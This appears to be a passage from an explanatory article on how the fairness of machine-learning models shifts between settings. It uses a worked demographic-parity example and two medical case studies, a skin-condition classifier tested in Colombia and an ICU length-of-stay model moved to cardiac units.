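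A more accurate classifier wouldn't prevent this. To accept 40% of each group in the first town, even a perfect classifier would have to reject a random third of group 0's positives and accept a random quarter of group 1's negatives. With the same adjustment, it would accept about 27% of group 0 and 55% of group 1 in the second town, a gap of 28 points. A larger model could therefore be more accurate under parity where the engineer tuned it but further from parity elsewhere. Neither medical study compared models of different sizes, so there is no direct test of this.

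Real datasets often differ in more ways than those in the example. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognize skin conditions in patients from two US states and tested it in Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 points to 12.86. The Colombian patients were older, and three conditions differed in frequency even after the researchers accounted for age and sex. The photographs also differed between the two datasets for patients with the same condition, age and sex, so neither of the two equations held.

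Fairness can change even within one hospital. In their second case, the team trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it in cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes rose from 1 point to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model did relatively badly on patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well on them in the cardiac units. A correction fitted in the general units to favor this age group could therefore make the cardiac predictions less fair.

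The team hadn't debiased either model, so these cases show how fairness changes between places, not how a particular fix fails. They do suggest that engineers should refit group cut-offs wherever they use a model. Refitting for demographic parity requires only the new patients' scores and group membership, while equalized odds also requires their true outcomes. A hospital would have those within days for length of stay, but perhaps not for months for some diagnoses.
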